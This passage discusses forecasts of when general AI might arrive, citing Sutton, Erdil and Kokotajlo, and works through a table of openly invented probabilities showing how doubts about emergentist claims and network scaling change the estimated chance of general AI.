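Doubts about language models do not imply a very long wait. Jin (2026) reports in *When Will the "Era of Experience" Have Its ChatGPT Moment?* that Sutton gives a 10% chance that people will understand intelligence deeply by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040. Erdil's median date for full automation, a different event, is also 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, puts it above 50%.

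### An example with invented probabilities

The table illustrates how much the emergentists' success would matter. It gives invented probabilities for the first four claims, each assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplying them gives the chance that all four are true. The fifth claim is about timing and would need a separate estimate.

| Invented case | People learn by general mechanisms | Networks are suitable learners | Data are rich enough | Growth leads to full generality | All four |
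|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Emergentists certainly right about people | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| More doubt about growth | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Removing all doubt about the emergentists' main claim raises the total only from 0.29 to 0.32. Changing the probability that growth leads to full generality, on which they offered no argument, from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts it to 0.06. (If evidence about children also made someone more confident that networks are suitable learners, it would have a larger effect.)

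These totals give the chance of reaching general AI by only one route, in which people learn by general mechanisms and larger networks eventually learn as much. Machines could also become general even if people rely on inborn grammar, or through a design unlike today's networks. If there is a 30% chance that some other route works when this one fails, the overall chance is 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.3, or about 0.50, at the starting point, and 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.3, or about 0.34, with more doubt about growth. The added doubt cuts the chance of this route by four-fifths but the overall chance by only about a third.
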